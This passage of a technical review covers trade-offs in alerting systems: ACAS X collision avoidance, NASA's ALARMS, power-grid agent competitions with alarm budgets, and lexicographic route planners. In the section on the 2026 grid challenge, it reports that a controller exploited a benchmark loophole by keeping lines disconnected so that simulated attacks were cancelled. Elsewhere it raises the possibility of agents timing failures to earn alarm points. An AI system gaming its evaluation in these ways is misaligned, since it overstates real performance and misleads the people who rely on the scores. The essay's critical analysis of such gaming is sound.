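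This method has an advantage over the interviews used for nuclear plants, because an expert who can't say whether an alert should cost 0.002 or 0.003 can still recognise that ten reversals in 21 seconds are unacceptable. The team examined hundreds of encounters in this way. But the costs depend on which encounters the experts looked at and on the simulator's assumptions. If simulated pilots responded faster than real ones, the team could settle on costs that delay alerts too long.

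### Tuning to the test

Stroeve makes this criticism in more detail in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*. When designers repeatedly adjust a system to improve its simulated results, the system can come to depend on the simulator's assumptions. A test that uses the same assumptions will not reveal this weakness. This is like testing a machine-learning model on the data used to train it.

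Stroeve examined how validation studies handle altimeter errors. The usual method simulates an encounter without errors and then adds a random error to the final separation, but in a real encounter an altimeter error can change the instruction ACAS X gives the pilots. In one simulation without errors, ACAS X changed its instruction from descend to climb, and the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart. With small sensor errors, it could instead tell the pilots to descend faster, which led to a near collision.

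Stroeve generated four sets of 50,000 encounters and simulated the altimeter errors as each encounter unfolded. The table shows how much this raised the estimated probability of a near collision compared with the usual method. ACAS Xa is the version of ACAS X for airliners.

| Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
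| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

The usual method therefore underestimated the risk more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. Stroeve suggests that designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to simulations that used this method. The percentages also exaggerate the practical difference, because ACAS Xa started from a considerably lower risk than TCAS in the encounters with turns, so a large percentage increase could still mean few additional near collisions. The four sets also don't reflect how often each kind of encounter happens in real airspace.

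Developers can point to separate tests. Holland and colleagues checked safety with a European encounter model as well as the US one, and planned flight tests. Stroeve accepts that using different encounter models for approval is common practice, but argues that this only partly solves the problem. Tests with different flight paths can still share unrealistic assumptions about sensors and pilots, and would then miss any weakness that comes from those assumptions. An independent test would have to vary those assumptions too.

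Outsiders would also find it hard to check how the system weighs collision risk against alerts. The published standard for ACAS Xa specifies 362 algorithms, but Stroeve notes that it omits the costs used to produce the tables. The costs in the 2013 report are from a development version, so the approved system may weigh alerts differently.

### Pilots who respond late

In Stroeve's simulations, the pilots' responses affected the risk much more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. The standard test model assumes that a pilot starts to respond five seconds after the first alert and then changes vertical speed at a fixed acceleration. Real pilots may respond later, more weakly or not at all.

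Responding late to an alert can be worse than ignoring it. In one simulated encounter, the aircraft passed 450 feet apart when one pilot ignored the alert. When that pilot instead responded slowly, the system reversed its instruction just as the pilot began to follow it, causing a near collision.

The model used to build the ACAS X table allows for a range of response delays, but none of its five variables describes how busy the pilots are or how many false alarms they have had that month. The model therefore can't represent the loss of trust that false alarms caused in the laboratory studies described earlier.

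### ALARMS: sharing hazards with the automation

*ALARMS* (Carlin, Schurr and Marecki, 2012) describes the Alerting and Reasoning Management System, a NASA-funded project that focused more on the pilot's workload. The system was meant to handle alerts from the whole aircraft, including ice protection, weather radar and navigation. The researchers identified 60 subsystems and 20 underlying hazards.

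ALARMS first estimates which hazards are present, since several alerts can have the same cause. It then assigns each hazard to the pilot or the automation, using an MDP in which actions take an uncertain amount of time. Having the pilot handle a hazard earns a higher reward but usually takes longer, and neither option earns a reward after a deadline.

For example, suppose the system earns 10 points if the pilot handles a hazard in time and 6 if the automation does. With 15 seconds left, the pilot has a 90% chance of finishing in time and the automation 95%. The expected rewards are 9 and 5.7, so the system should give the hazard to the pilot. With 5 seconds left, the chances are 40% and 90% and the expected rewards are 4 and 5.4, so the system should give it to the automation.

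The demonstration included a weather hazard and a deviation from the planned altitude. When there was plenty of time, ALARMS assigned both to the pilot. Closer to the deadline, it assigned the altitude deviation, which was less severe, to the automation. When the researchers raised the reward for correcting the altitude, it assigned the weather hazard to the automation instead. In the model, pilots work less efficiently during landing, and ALARMS switched to automation earlier in that phase.

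Workload therefore affects the decision, but only through the phase of flight. The model treats two pilots who are landing as equally busy, even if one is also dealing with an engine fault. Carlin and colleagues left a more detailed model of workload for later work. They also assumed that the pilot or the automation would eventually resolve any hazard assigned to them, so their model can't represent a pilot who ignores an alert or responds wrongly.

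ALARMS assigns no penalty to alerts themselves. An alert affects its calculations only through the time a pilot needs to deal with the hazard, so nothing in the model discourages needless alerts to an idle pilot. ACAS X, by contrast, penalizes each alert but does not measure workload. There is also much less evidence for ALARMS than for ACAS X, because the researchers calculated policies for a few situations but did not test them with pilots.

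### Where ACAS X stood in 2026

US operating rules allow airlines to use ACAS Xa in place of TCAS. The FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, but nobody had applied for certification under it by September 2023, according to the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023). Europe did not yet allow the system at that time. The FAA has since listed an updated standard for ACAS Xa and marked the one for TCAS as historical.

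Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, reports that Europe approved ACAS Xa in March 2025. Bianco also writes that the system has operated on commercial aircraft "for years", but names no airline or aircraft, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the FAA's 2023 account. Stroeve, whose paper cites work from 2024, still describes TCAS as the system in current commercial use. It is therefore unclear how many airlines, if any, fly with ACAS Xa.

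Congress has considered requiring ACAS X since a mid-air collision near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025. AVI-GO's *ALERT Act Passes House; Business Jet Operators Temporarily Exempt from Mandatory Retrofit* (2026) reports that the House passed a bill in April requiring ACAS X on larger aircraft that must already carry TCAS. The bill would also require ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Noëth's *US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties reached an agreement in principle in November to require ADS-B In.

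The airliner version might not have prevented that accident. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* describes an MIT simulation that tested several warning systems in a recreation of the collision. Only ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, consistently avoided it. The FAA's 2023 presentation listed that version as still in development.

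## A power-grid agent with a limited number of alarms

ACAS X assigns a penalty to each alert. A 2021 competition called "Learning to run a power network with trust" instead gave each agent a small supply of alarms that refilled slowly. The agents ran a simulated electricity grid and could warn a human operator when they expected to lose control of it.

The French grid operator RTE launched the competition series in 2019 to encourage research on reinforcement learning for grid control (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). The early editions tested only how well an agent ran the grid. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 edition, which about 100 people entered. Marot and colleagues expected human operators to stay in charge for the foreseeable future, so they wanted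 an agent that could recognise when to hand over to an operator.

### Running the grid

Electricity spreads across the network according to the laws of physics, so operators can't send it down a chosen line. When one line fails, its power shifts to others and may overload them. In the competition, a line disconnected automatically if it stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, which could overload another line and start a chain of failures.

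Each run covered one week in five-minute steps and ended early if any customers lost power, which counted as a blackout. At each step the agent could switch lines or rearrange connections inside a substation, which cost little. It could also change the output of power stations, which cost more. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions.

A separate program, called the opponent, disconnected one of ten lines about once a day for two to eight hours. It chose heavily loaded lines more often, and the agents could not predict when it would act.

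### A budget for the operator's attention

The organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget. Sending an alarm uses 1 unit. At every step without an alarm, the budget grows by 1.5/288 of a unit, or 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent with less than 1 unit can't send an alarm, however serious the problem.

Each alarm therefore takes 16 hours to replace. An agent that starts with a full budget can send three alarms in a row, but no more than 13 in a week. Unused alarms have no value once the week is over.

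The final score was 70% operating cost and 30% alarms. For each run, the alarm part worked as follows:

- If there was no blackout, the agent got 100 points.
- If there was a blackout without a valid warning, it got −200 points.
- If it had warned the operator between 10 and 60 minutes ahead, it got up to 100 points, with the most for a warning 35 minutes ahead.

The organisers considered 35 minutes' warning ideal for an operator to study the problem and make a decision. A warning less than 10 minutes ahead would come too late, and one more than an hour ahead would not be selective enough. The agent also had to identify which of three regions the trouble would start in, and naming the wrong one reduced the points by a third.

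The published formula for a valid warning is:

points = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes ahead| / 25) × region factor

The region factor is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for the wrong one. A warning 20 minutes ahead is 15 minutes from the ideal, so it scores 100 × (1 − 15/25) = 40 points for the right region and about 27 for the wrong one.

The competition seems to have used a more generous formula. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward* squares the fraction 15/25, which gives 64 points for the right region and about 43 for the wrong one. Marot and colleagues list two warnings sent 20 minutes ahead, and both earned 42.7 points.

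A perfectly timed warning before a blackout raised the alarm score by 300 points compared with no warning. Because the alarm score had a weight of 30%, this added 90 points to the run's final score, the same as 129 more points of operating score would have added. A blackout with a perfectly timed warning earned the same alarm score as no blackout, so only the operating score penalised the blackout itself. An agent that expected to fail could in theory have gained by timing its failure to suit an earlier alarm. Marot and colleagues looked for this in the failed runs of the two best agents and did not find it.

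### What a false alarm cost

The alarm score had no penalty for false alarms. An agent that completed the week got 100 points whether it had sent no alarms or 13. If a blackout occurred, only the best valid warning counted. A false alarm therefore hurt the agent only if it left the agent unable to send an alarm it needed later.

This limit was still enough to make random alarms almost useless. Warnings count only in a 50-minute window before the blackout. An agent that sent alarms at random at the refill rate of 1.5 a day would average about 0.05 alarms per window (1.5 × 50/1,440). To guarantee one in every window, it would have to send an alarm every 50 minutes, or about 29 a day, 19 times the refill rate.

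An agent that could tell when danger was near had a much easier task. With a full budget, it could send three alarms 50 minutes apart and cover nearly all blackouts within a period of about two and a half hours.

Sending an alarm is also riskier when fewer are left. The budget stops growing at its maximum of 3 alarms, so an agent that sends one from a full budget will be back at 3 after 16 hours. It is worse off only if it needs more than two others in the meantime. With 1 alarm left, a false alarm leaves the agent unable to warn anyone for the next 16 hours. A well-designed agent should therefore send an alarm on weak evidence when its budget is full and require much stronger evidence when the budget is nearly empty.

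### How the best agents decided when to warn

The table shows the final scores of the top five entries.

| Entry | Final score | Operating score | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

Each entry beat the one below it on both measures, so these five would have finished in the same order under any weights. This is partly because the two measures overlap. An agent that avoids blackouts gets 100 alarm points for every completed week, even if its alarms are poor.

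The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 test weeks. Xd_silly, the winner, used a neural network to search for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, then simulated the most promising ones. It sent an alarm only if none of them worked, and waited at least three steps before sending another.

SupremaciaChina chose actions one step at a time from a list of effective ones. Its alarm rules checked for overloads and disconnected lines and left at least five steps between alarms. A learned model also estimated how appropriate an alarm would be, and the agent could send one when the estimate was above 70%. In validation runs, the rules and model together scored a few points better than the rules alone.

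Xd_silly sent fewer alarms than SupremaciaChina, 0.63 a day compared with 0.78, and had less than 1 unit in its budget only 1.5% of the time, compared with 10%. If those daily averages apply to all the simulated days, Xd_silly sent about 83 alarms, and 5 of them earned points as warnings of a blackout. Some of the others may have been reasonable, because the agent could have solved a real problem after reporting it. An operator would still have studied about 16 alarms for each one that earned points.

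### Late warnings and wrong regions

Between them, the two agents had blackouts in nine of the test weeks. The table gives the time of each agent's best alarm.

| Test week | Xd_silly: minutes ahead | Points | SupremaciaChina: minutes ahead | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December, first | 10 | −200 | 10 | −200 |
| December, second | 45 | 56 | 40 | 64 |
| January, first | 20 | 42.7 | 75 | −200 |
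| January, second | 35 | 66.7 | 45 | 56 |
| February | 10 | −200 | 15 | 24 |
| March | No blackout | 100 | 10 | −200 |
| June | 35 | 100 | No blackout | 100 |
| November, first | 40 | 64 | 10 | −200 |
| November, second | 10 | −200 | 20 | 42.7 |

Xd_silly gave a valid warning in five of its eight blackouts and SupremaciaChina in four of its eight. Most of the late warnings followed an attack on a high-voltage line, when the grid collapsed too quickly for the agent to send a useful alarm.

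The points also show how often the agents identified the right region. Only the June warning earned the full amount available for its timing. The other eight earned two-thirds of it, so they named the wrong region or, under the rule in RTE's code, more than one. An operator who trusted these alarms would usually have started by looking at the wrong part of the grid.

In the first January week, SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and then ran out of budget. It received the same −200 points as an agent that had sent no alarm, although many operators would prefer an early warning to none. Xd_silly survived that episode with four actions and still had enough budget for a valid warning when it failed near the end of the week. Marot and colleagues note that some of the well-timed alarms were lucky. In the second December and January weeks, both agents ran out of budget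 at about the right moment and would probably have sent another alarm if they could have.

The February result was even more arbitrary. Both agents sent their alarm 100 minutes into the week, but SupremaciaChina's grid lasted five minutes longer, so its alarm was valid and the other agent's was late. This made a difference of 224 alarm points, or 2.8 points in the final score over all 24 weeks.

Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on two other agents. One took no action, and the other used simulation to choose its actions. Neither completed any of the 24 test scenarios, each of which was a month long. The first rule sent an alarm if a line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second rule also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack, and sent an alarm if the result looked dangerous.

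| Agent | Valid warnings with the first rule | Valid warnings with the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Chooses actions by simulation | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The agent that did nothing was easier to warn about because its overloads nearly always led to blackouts. The more capable agent solved many of its overloads, so the rules used up its limited alarms on problems it went on to fix. Its remaining failures were also harder to predict. A high rate of valid warnings can therefore indicate a poor controller, which is a good reason to score operation and alarms together.

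### The 2023 edition: a penalty for needless alerts

RTE and the Île-de-France region organised the 2023 edition, which used a larger grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. The agents now had to indicate in advance which lines they could not safely lose. If the opponent disconnected a line, the organisers checked whether the agent had sent an alert about it beforehand and whether a blackout followed within an hour.

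RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives these default rewards for training an agent:

| After an attack on the line | Alert sent | No alert sent |
|---|---|---|
| Grid survives for an hour | −1 | 1 |
| Blackout within an hour | 2 | −10 |

A needless alert now directly lowers the agent's score by 2 points compared with silence, while a missing alert lowers it by 12 points compared with a warning. By the earlier formula F/(F + M), the agent should send an alert when the probability that losing the line would cause a blackout is above 2/14, or about 14%.

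The new rule is also fairer to an agent that can't predict the opponent, because the agent only has to judge what would happen if an attack came. But the rule doesn't limit the number of alerts. The reward code contains no attention budget, and an alert about a line the opponent never attacks carries no penalty. An agent could leave an alert on for a risky line all week, like the lights at Three Mile Island that were always on.

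The official score gave 60% of the weight to operating cost, 25% to alerts and 15% to the use of renewable energy (RTE, 2023). These weights decided the winner, according to the results in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, the winning company.

| Entry | Final score | Operating score | Renewables score | Alert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
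| Second place | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third place | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The second-placed agent ran the grid slightly better and wasted less renewable energy, but Artelys had a much better alert score. If the organisers had given alerts a weight below about 19% and kept the other two weights in the same proportion, Artelys would have come second.

### Grid control without an alert score

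A later competition, the 2026 challenge run by the EU research project AI4REALNET, dropped alerts from the score. Operation counts for 80% of the score and low-carbon energy for 20%. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that completed 189 of 208 test scenarios. The entry simulates the next ten minutes for each promising action and picks the action with the lowest cost.

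Part of its success came from a loophole. The opponent cancelled an attack if any line it could attack in that region was already out of service. The controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each region, choosing lines whose loss would do little harm. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the benchmark's rules. A storm can hit a region even when one of its lines is already disconnected, so the 189 completed scenarios overstate how well the controller would handle real outages.

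A grid company might also want to review one choice in the controller's weights. When the controller adjusts generation, it gives priority to relieving overloads. But when it prepares for a scheduled line outage, its weights put a smaller penalty on breaking a security limit than on curtailing wind or solar power to stay within it.

Other researchers are adding objectives that the competitions left out. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk, 2026) describes an agent trained to prevent overloads and damp oscillations, which are swings in power that can grow until the system fails. The paper cites the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, when operators' actions to reduce oscillations appear to have contributed to the rapid rise in voltage that preceded the collapse.

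The agent's reward is a weighted sum with weights that the researchers set by hand. Each overload subtracts 25 points, and each overload that would occur if one line failed subtracts 0.5. Changing generation by 1 megawatt subtracts 0.02, while an extra percentage point of damping adds 0.2. The agent would therefore change generation by up to 10 megawatts to gain one percentage point of damping. It would also accept one more possible overload in exchange for 2.5 percentage points of damping. It would almost never accept an actual overload, because damping would have to rise by 125 percentage points to make up for it.

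Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the agent on 500 new load patterns in a small simulated grid. Five copies trained with the damping reward had average scores between 56.6 and 58.9 points, compared with 51.2 to 53.0 for copies trained without it. A policy that acted only on actual or possible overloads averaged −7.2. Both kinds of trained agent kept overloads negligible.

The comparison of total scores is biased towards the new agent, since the test awarded points for damping and the other copies had not trained for it. The physical results are more convincing. In the 20 test cases the researchers examined for major faults, the grid could withstand a fault for longer at the new agent's settings than at the settings of the policy that mostly waited. The researchers tried only one set of non-zero weights, so a grid company can't see from the results what other compromises were possible. The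 reward also has no term for the operator's attention.

### Assistants for grid operators

Some recent tools leave the choice between objectives to operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which offers control-room operators several plans for relieving an overloaded grid and leaves them in full control. Operators don't have to accept a designer's weighting of the objectives, but they need time to compare the plans.

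Language-model assistants mostly act on request. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) presents GridDebugAgent, which its developers tested on 39 simulated failures. In one example, a user asks it to disconnect a line and report any problems. It finds that the voltage is too high in two places, lowers the generators' settings and repeats the calculation to confirm that the problem is gone. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes another system, Grid-Agent, which tries its repairs in an isolated simulation and can undo them.

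False alarms would also be a problem for a tool that warns operators about a failing agent. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) describes a program that recognises a struggling agent with 87% accuracy and could alert the operator 25 minutes before a failure, early enough to count as a warning in the 2021 competition. But if the program ran every five minutes and was wrong in 13% of checks made while the agent was working normally, it would raise about 37 false alarms a day, roughly 25 times the rate at which the attention budget refills.

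### Does the budget resemble human attention?

Unlike a fixed threshold, the budget makes the agent take account of the alarms it has already sent and limits how many the operator can receive, however badly the agent behaves.

In other ways it is a poor model of a person. An alarm uses 1 unit whether it is raised on a quiet night or during a storm. Three alarms within ten minutes use the same number of units as three spread over a week, although each is supposed to start a study that takes around 35 minutes. If alarms were raised at the refill rate, the studies would take about 52 minutes a day, which seems manageable. Three alarms at once would require an hour and three-quarters of work, and the blackout might be less than an hour away.

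The calculation also leaves out trust. Marot and colleagues write that a relevant warning should strengthen the relationship between operator and agent, and that an irrelevant one should weaken it. But in the competition, both kinds of alarm used 1 unit of the budget and the refill rate never changed, so an agent with a long record of false alarms had the same budget as a reliable one. The cry-wolf studies suggest that a real operator would by then be ignoring many of the unreliable agent's warnings.

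The hard limit would be difficult to defend in a control room, because an agent that had used up its alarms on false ones could not warn operators of a blackout it clearly predicted. A penalty that grew with each alarm would discourage needless alarms without blocking a necessary one.

The budget also limits only a small part of what operators have to read. *Building smarter grids with AI*, a presentation on EU research projects, reports up to 200 alarm messages a minute during outages. An agent that sends 1.5 alarms a day adds almost nothing to that total, but operators could easily miss its warning among the other messages.

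No operators took part in the 2021 evaluation, so nobody received the alarms, and the simulated grid collapsed in the same way whether or not the agent had sent one. The results can't show whether 35 minutes is enough time to prevent a blackout, or whether people can handle 1.5 of these studies a day on top of their other work. Marot and colleagues report no measurements of operators to support either number, and say that later competitions might adjust the 35 minutes.

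The 2023 results also came from simulation. Artelys writes that before operators can use such agents, the most crucial task is probably designing an interface to help them make decisions. The company is developing a decision-support tool with the grid operator TenneT and its control-room staff.

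## A shared-control car: travel time against driver fatigue

Unlike the agents in the grid competitions, which kept the same priorities all week, a driver can change priorities during a single trip, because someone who sets out alert and in a hurry may be dangerously tired an hour later. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) presents a route planner that puts travel time first while the driver is alert and fatigue first once the driver is tired.

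The car can drive itself on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles an hour, and the driver has to steer on all others. At each intersection the planner chooses the next road and whether the car should drive itself there. It has two costs to keep down:

- time: the seconds spent on each road, plus 5 seconds for traffic lights, turns and delays
- fatigue: the time that a tired driver spends driving by hand.

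In the model, an alert driver has a 10% chance of becoming tired on each stretch of road. At that rate, about 65% of drivers who set out alert would be tired after ten intersections, which is much faster than most people tire. The model also treats a tired driver as safe whenever the car drives itself, which assumes the car never needs a person to step in. A test car in Tempe, Arizona, did need a person to step in before it killed a pedestrian in 2018.

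### How the planner chooses a road

The model is a lexicographic MDP, an MDP with several rewards or costs ranked by priority. Wray and colleagues added slack and let the ranking depend on the state. For each road out of an intersection, their algorithm calculates the expected total of the first cost for the rest of the trip. It keeps the best road and any others whose totals are within the slack of the best, then chooses the one with the lowest second cost.

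They allowed a total slack of 10 seconds on travel time, so that an alert driver could take a slightly slower route with more self-driving. But the planner decides at every intersection, and if it gave up 10 seconds each time, the delays could add up to several minutes. It therefore uses a smaller slack for each decision:

slack per step = (1 − γ) × total slack

Here γ is the discount factor. If every decision loses the full slack per step, η, the discounted loss is η + γη + γ²η + …, which adds up to η/(1 − γ). The rule sets this sum equal to the total slack. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a total slack of 10 seconds, each decision can lose 0.01 × 10, or 0.1 second.

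Suppose an alert driver reaches an intersection with three ways to go. The figures are hypothetical, and the last column allows for the chance that the driver will become tired later.

| Road | Expected time left | Expected tired driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Side street | 300.00 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Avenue | 300.08 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Highway | 308.00 seconds | 5 seconds |

The avenue is within 0.1 second of the fastest road but the highway is not, so the planner compares only the side street and the avenue, and chooses the avenue. If the driver were already tired, the planner would minimize fatigue first, with no slack, and would choose the road with the least manual driving, probably the highway.

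The rule is very cautious. On a trip with 20 intersections, the planner could lose at most 2 of the 10 seconds. Wray and colleagues call it a worst-case guarantee that designers can relax.

### Road maps of ten cities

The planner was tested on real road data for parts of ten US cities. In an example from central Boston, it sent an alert driver along a fairly direct route and a tired driver along a longer one where the car could drive itself.

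The figures for the ten cities cover only computing time. On an ordinary processor, the lexicographic planner took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as a planner that used a weighted sum. Planning for the New York map, which has 3,608 states, took about four and a half hours, and a graphics processor cut this to under nine minutes. The resulting policy covers every intersection on the map, so a driver who misses a turn doesn't have to wait for a new calculation, but changing the destination requires one.

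Wray and colleagues did not report how much longer the trips took or how much tired driving they avoided. They chose the 10 seconds themselves, and no drivers took part. The experiment shows that the method is practical to compute, but not whether drivers would be safer or would accept the delays.

### Why no fixed price gives the same routes

A planner with a weighted sum needs a price for fatigue. Let p be the number of minutes of travel time that the planner would give up to avoid one minute of tired driving. Now consider two intersections:

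- At the first, the driver is alert. The side streets save 1 minute compared with the highway but add an expected 2 minutes of tired driving later on. With time first, the planner takes the side streets. A weighted sum agrees only if 2p is at most 1, so p can't be above 0.5.
- At the second, the driver is tired. The highway takes 2 minutes longer but avoids 1 minute of driving by hand. With fatigue first, the planner takes the highway. A weighted sum agrees only if p is at least 2.

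Wray and colleagues use a four-state model to prove that no single weighting of the objectives can always reproduce a lexicographic policy. In each state the agent can stay or leave, and the lexicographic policy is to stay in all four. In two of the states, a weighted sum gives that result only if the first objective has a weight of exactly one third and ties are broken in favor of staying. In the other two, the weight would have to be exactly two thirds.

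The proof depends on the order of priorities changing with the state. If fatigue always came first, without slack, a large enough weight on tired driving would lead to the same choices, as it did for the four policies in the first section. A road map allows only a finite number of policies that don't use chance or memory, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in tired driving between them. If that difference is 1 second and no two policies differ by more than an hour in travel time, fatigue will come first whenever a second of tired driving counts more than 3,600 times as much as a second of travel time.

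### Two planners in one car

Wray and colleagues also show that their policy is an equilibrium of a game in which each group of states is a player. In the car, one player chooses the roads while the driver is alert, and the other chooses them while the driver is tired. Within the slack, neither player can do better by its own priorities if it alone changes its choices.

This exposes a weakness of changing the order. The "alert" player mainly minimizes travel time, so it may take the car deep into side streets even if the driver will probably be tired before the end, whereas a sensible driver would plan for the fatigue in advance. The "tired" player must then continue from a position that its own priorities would have ruled out. Slack reduces this problem, but only by a few seconds' worth of detours.

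An agent that switches between two sets of priorities can also get stuck in a loop. A reactor controller might put output first in normal operation and raise the power until the plant nears a limit. It would then put safety first and reduce the power, return to normal operation, and start raising the power again.

Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, developed a way to prevent such loops. Their planner computes a separate policy for each context, such as a highway or a construction zone, and combines them. It then checks for states from which the agent can never reach its goal. If it finds any, it replans the least important context involved while keeping the choices in more important ones fixed, and moves up the ranking until the loop disappears.

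Rustagi and colleagues tested this in simulations of an underwater robot, a warehouse robot and a taxi. The check raised the share of runs in which the agents reached their goals from 88%, 83% and 95%, respectively, to 100% for all three. However, someone now has to rank the contexts as well as the objectives within each one. They acknowledge that such rankings often rest on experts' subjective judgement and have ethical consequences.

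### Slack over a whole trip

In the example with three roads, taking the highway would have cut tired driving from 45 seconds to 5. It would have added 8 seconds to the trip, which was within the total slack of 10, but the planner rejected it because no single decision could add more than 0.1 second. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein warn in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022) that limiting slack at each step can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best one.

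Their method applies the slack to the whole trip. It first finds the lowest expected travel time, which is 300 seconds in the example. It then minimises tired driving among all policies that average at most 310 seconds. The car can therefore take the highway, as long as later decisions don't add more than 2 seconds.

The second step is a constrained MDP, in which the agent optimises one objective while keeping the expected totals of others within set limits. Linear programming is a standard way to solve it. The unknowns are how many times, on average, the car will take each road from each state. The car must leave each state except the start and the destination as often as it arrives there. The time on each road multiplied by how often the car takes it, summed over all roads, must be no more than 310 seconds.

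As with the earlier limit on misses, the best policy may be partly random. Miura and colleagues give an example with two paths. The first has a cost of 0 on the main objective and 1 on the other, and the second has a cost of 1 on the main objective and 0 on the other. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the second path 30% of the time, which lowers the average cost on the other objective to 0.7. A policy with no randomness has to take the first path every time, so its cost on that objective is 1. Finding the best policy with no randomness is also NP-hard, so the computing time can become impractical on large problems.

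In a simulated search-and-rescue task, the older rule made results jump as the slack increased, while the new method traded time for fuel gradually. On two of three simulated racetracks, the two methods gave similar values, although the older rule's results fluctuated more. The new method uses one order for the whole trip, so it does not by itself correct the planner whose order changes when the driver gets tired.

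A designer could also skip the first step and set a fixed limit of 310 seconds. If roadworks then raised the fastest time to 330 seconds, no route would meet that limit, whereas a slack of 10 seconds would raise the limit to 340 seconds. Miura and colleagues consider this an advantage of slack, since people may find it easier to say how much delay they would accept than to choose a limit in advance.

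For safety, a fixed limit can be better than slack. If even the safest plan had a 10% chance of damaging a reactor core, a slack of one percentage point would allow a plan with an 11% chance. A fixed limit below 10% would rule out every plan. The reactor adviser NAMAC used its temperature limit this way.

### Safety strictly first

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) allow no slack. They consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe one. They prove that an agent with this preference, if it otherwise follows the usual rules for choosing between gambles, must prefer the option with the highest probability of staying safe. It breaks ties by the expected reward if the bad outcome doesn't happen.

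Like other strict rankings, this preference generally can't be reduced to a single reward, although Shakerinava and colleagues accept that one may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment. They also prove that, with suitable discounting, a strict ranking always has a policy that makes no random choices and is best from every starting state. A constrained MDP may have no such policy, so two cars at the same intersection could need different instructions because they started in different places. This fits the two-path example, where random choices help only because slack turns the first objective into a limit.

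Exact ties are rare, so a planner that follows a strict order without slack would usually optimise the first objective and ignore the rest. Wray and Zilberstein give this as the reason for using slack in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. In a control room, the planner could choose between actions based on a difference much smaller than the error in the estimated accident probabilities. Shakerinava and colleagues agree that strict orders suit only objectives that nobody should trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

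Another problem is that the 2015 planner measures safety by adding up costs over time, while damage to nuclear fuel may depend on the highest temperature the fuel reaches. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) lets an objective depend on the worst single step instead. The planner must track the worst step so far, because only a worse one will add to the cost.

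Under this objective, steps that are no worse than an earlier bad step add no penalty, so the agent may circle forever without reaching its goal. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of steps. A reactor controller with the same objective would incur no further penalty for letting the reactor return to its earlier peak temperature, so it would need a second objective for the time spent there.

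### A plant monitor with changing priorities

A plant monitor could prioritize limiting alerts during steady operation, when most alerts are false, and prioritize safety during an upset, when a missed fault is more likely to matter. With the policies from the first section, it would use C during steady operation (2 alerts per shift and 10 misses per 1,000 faults) and switch to A during an upset (20 alerts per shift and 1 miss per 1,000 faults).

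Both orders need slack or a limit if the monitor can choose from every possible policy. Otherwise, minimizing alerts first leads it to send none, and minimizing misses first can lead it to send an alert at every check.

Lesser and Abate face the same difficulty in *Multi-Objective Optimal Control with Safety as a Priority*, with a boiler that slowly clogs. A noisy sensor estimates the clogging on a scale from 0 to 100, and the boiler is effectively broken at 80. Cleaning it costs €100, while running it costs €0.05 per step for each point of clogging. A plan based only on safety would clean the boiler all the time.

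Their planner therefore allows a small reduction in the probability of staying below 80 and minimises cost within that tolerance. It divides the tolerance equally among the steps instead of using a discount factor. A tolerance of 5 percentage points over 100 steps works out to 0.05 points per step if the calculation is exact, and less if it is approximate.

### Mistaking an upset for steady running

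A monitor that changes its priorities also has to recognise which state the plant is in. Suppose it is wrong 10% of the time in each state, regardless of how hard a fault is to detect. In an upset, it would run A 90% of the time and C 10%, and miss an average of 1.9 faults per 1,000 instead of 1. In steady running, it would average 3.8 alerts per shift instead of 2.

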